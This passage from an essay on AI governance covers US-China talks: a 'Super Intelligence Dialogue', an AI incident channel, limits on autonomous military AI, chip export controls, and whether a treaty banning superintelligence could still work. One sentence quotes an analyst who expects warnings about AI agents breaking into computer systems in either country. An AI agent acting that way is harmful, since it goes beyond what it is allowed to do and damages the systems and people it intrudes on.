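His administration is nevertheless talking to China. At a summit in September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The name is misleading because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes an analyst who expects the channel to carry warnings about AI agents that break into computer systems in either country. McGuire thought the September results might already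 be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Neither account mentions a limit on how capable AI may become.

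The United States and China are also in dispute over the chips that a treaty would have to control. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centers in other countries. It now requires licenses to ship such chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. The draft treaty would normally allow supervised sales of AI chips between members, so the United States would have to abandon much of this policy towards China.

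### Whether the window is still open

The best argument that there is still time is that nobody has superintelligence and only a few companies could soon be in a position to try to build it. Those companies depend on chips from a handful of factories, and governments can find most of the large data centers. A ban may become harder to enforce as chips spread and training gets cheaper, which is a reason to act early. The American and Chinese governments also don't have to begin with a full treaty. Scher and colleagues list a hotline among the measures governments could take immediately, and describe a possible first stage in which the two countries' leaders declare certain uses of AI off limits. The incident channel and the Shenzhen talks are small steps in that direction. The ban on bombs in orbit also began with statements of intent, four years before it became binding.

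The best argument that it is too late to ban superintelligence in advance is that governments would now have to stop work already under way. Trained models and the knowledge of how to make them have spread, and some newer systems give better answers when they compute for longer, which a limit on training does not address. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not clearly able to do enough AI research to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. If later models can, inspectors would have to monitor what finished models are doing as well as how models are trained, and finished models are much harder to monitor.

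The second argument is stronger against the draft as written, because the draft's training limit would stop work that companies are already doing. Governments could instead set the limit just above the largest training runs so far. Companies could then continue all their current work, and the ban would be preemptive in the same sense as the Cold War bans. But improved methods would let companies build more capable models under that limit, and nobody knows whether the danger begins above or below it.
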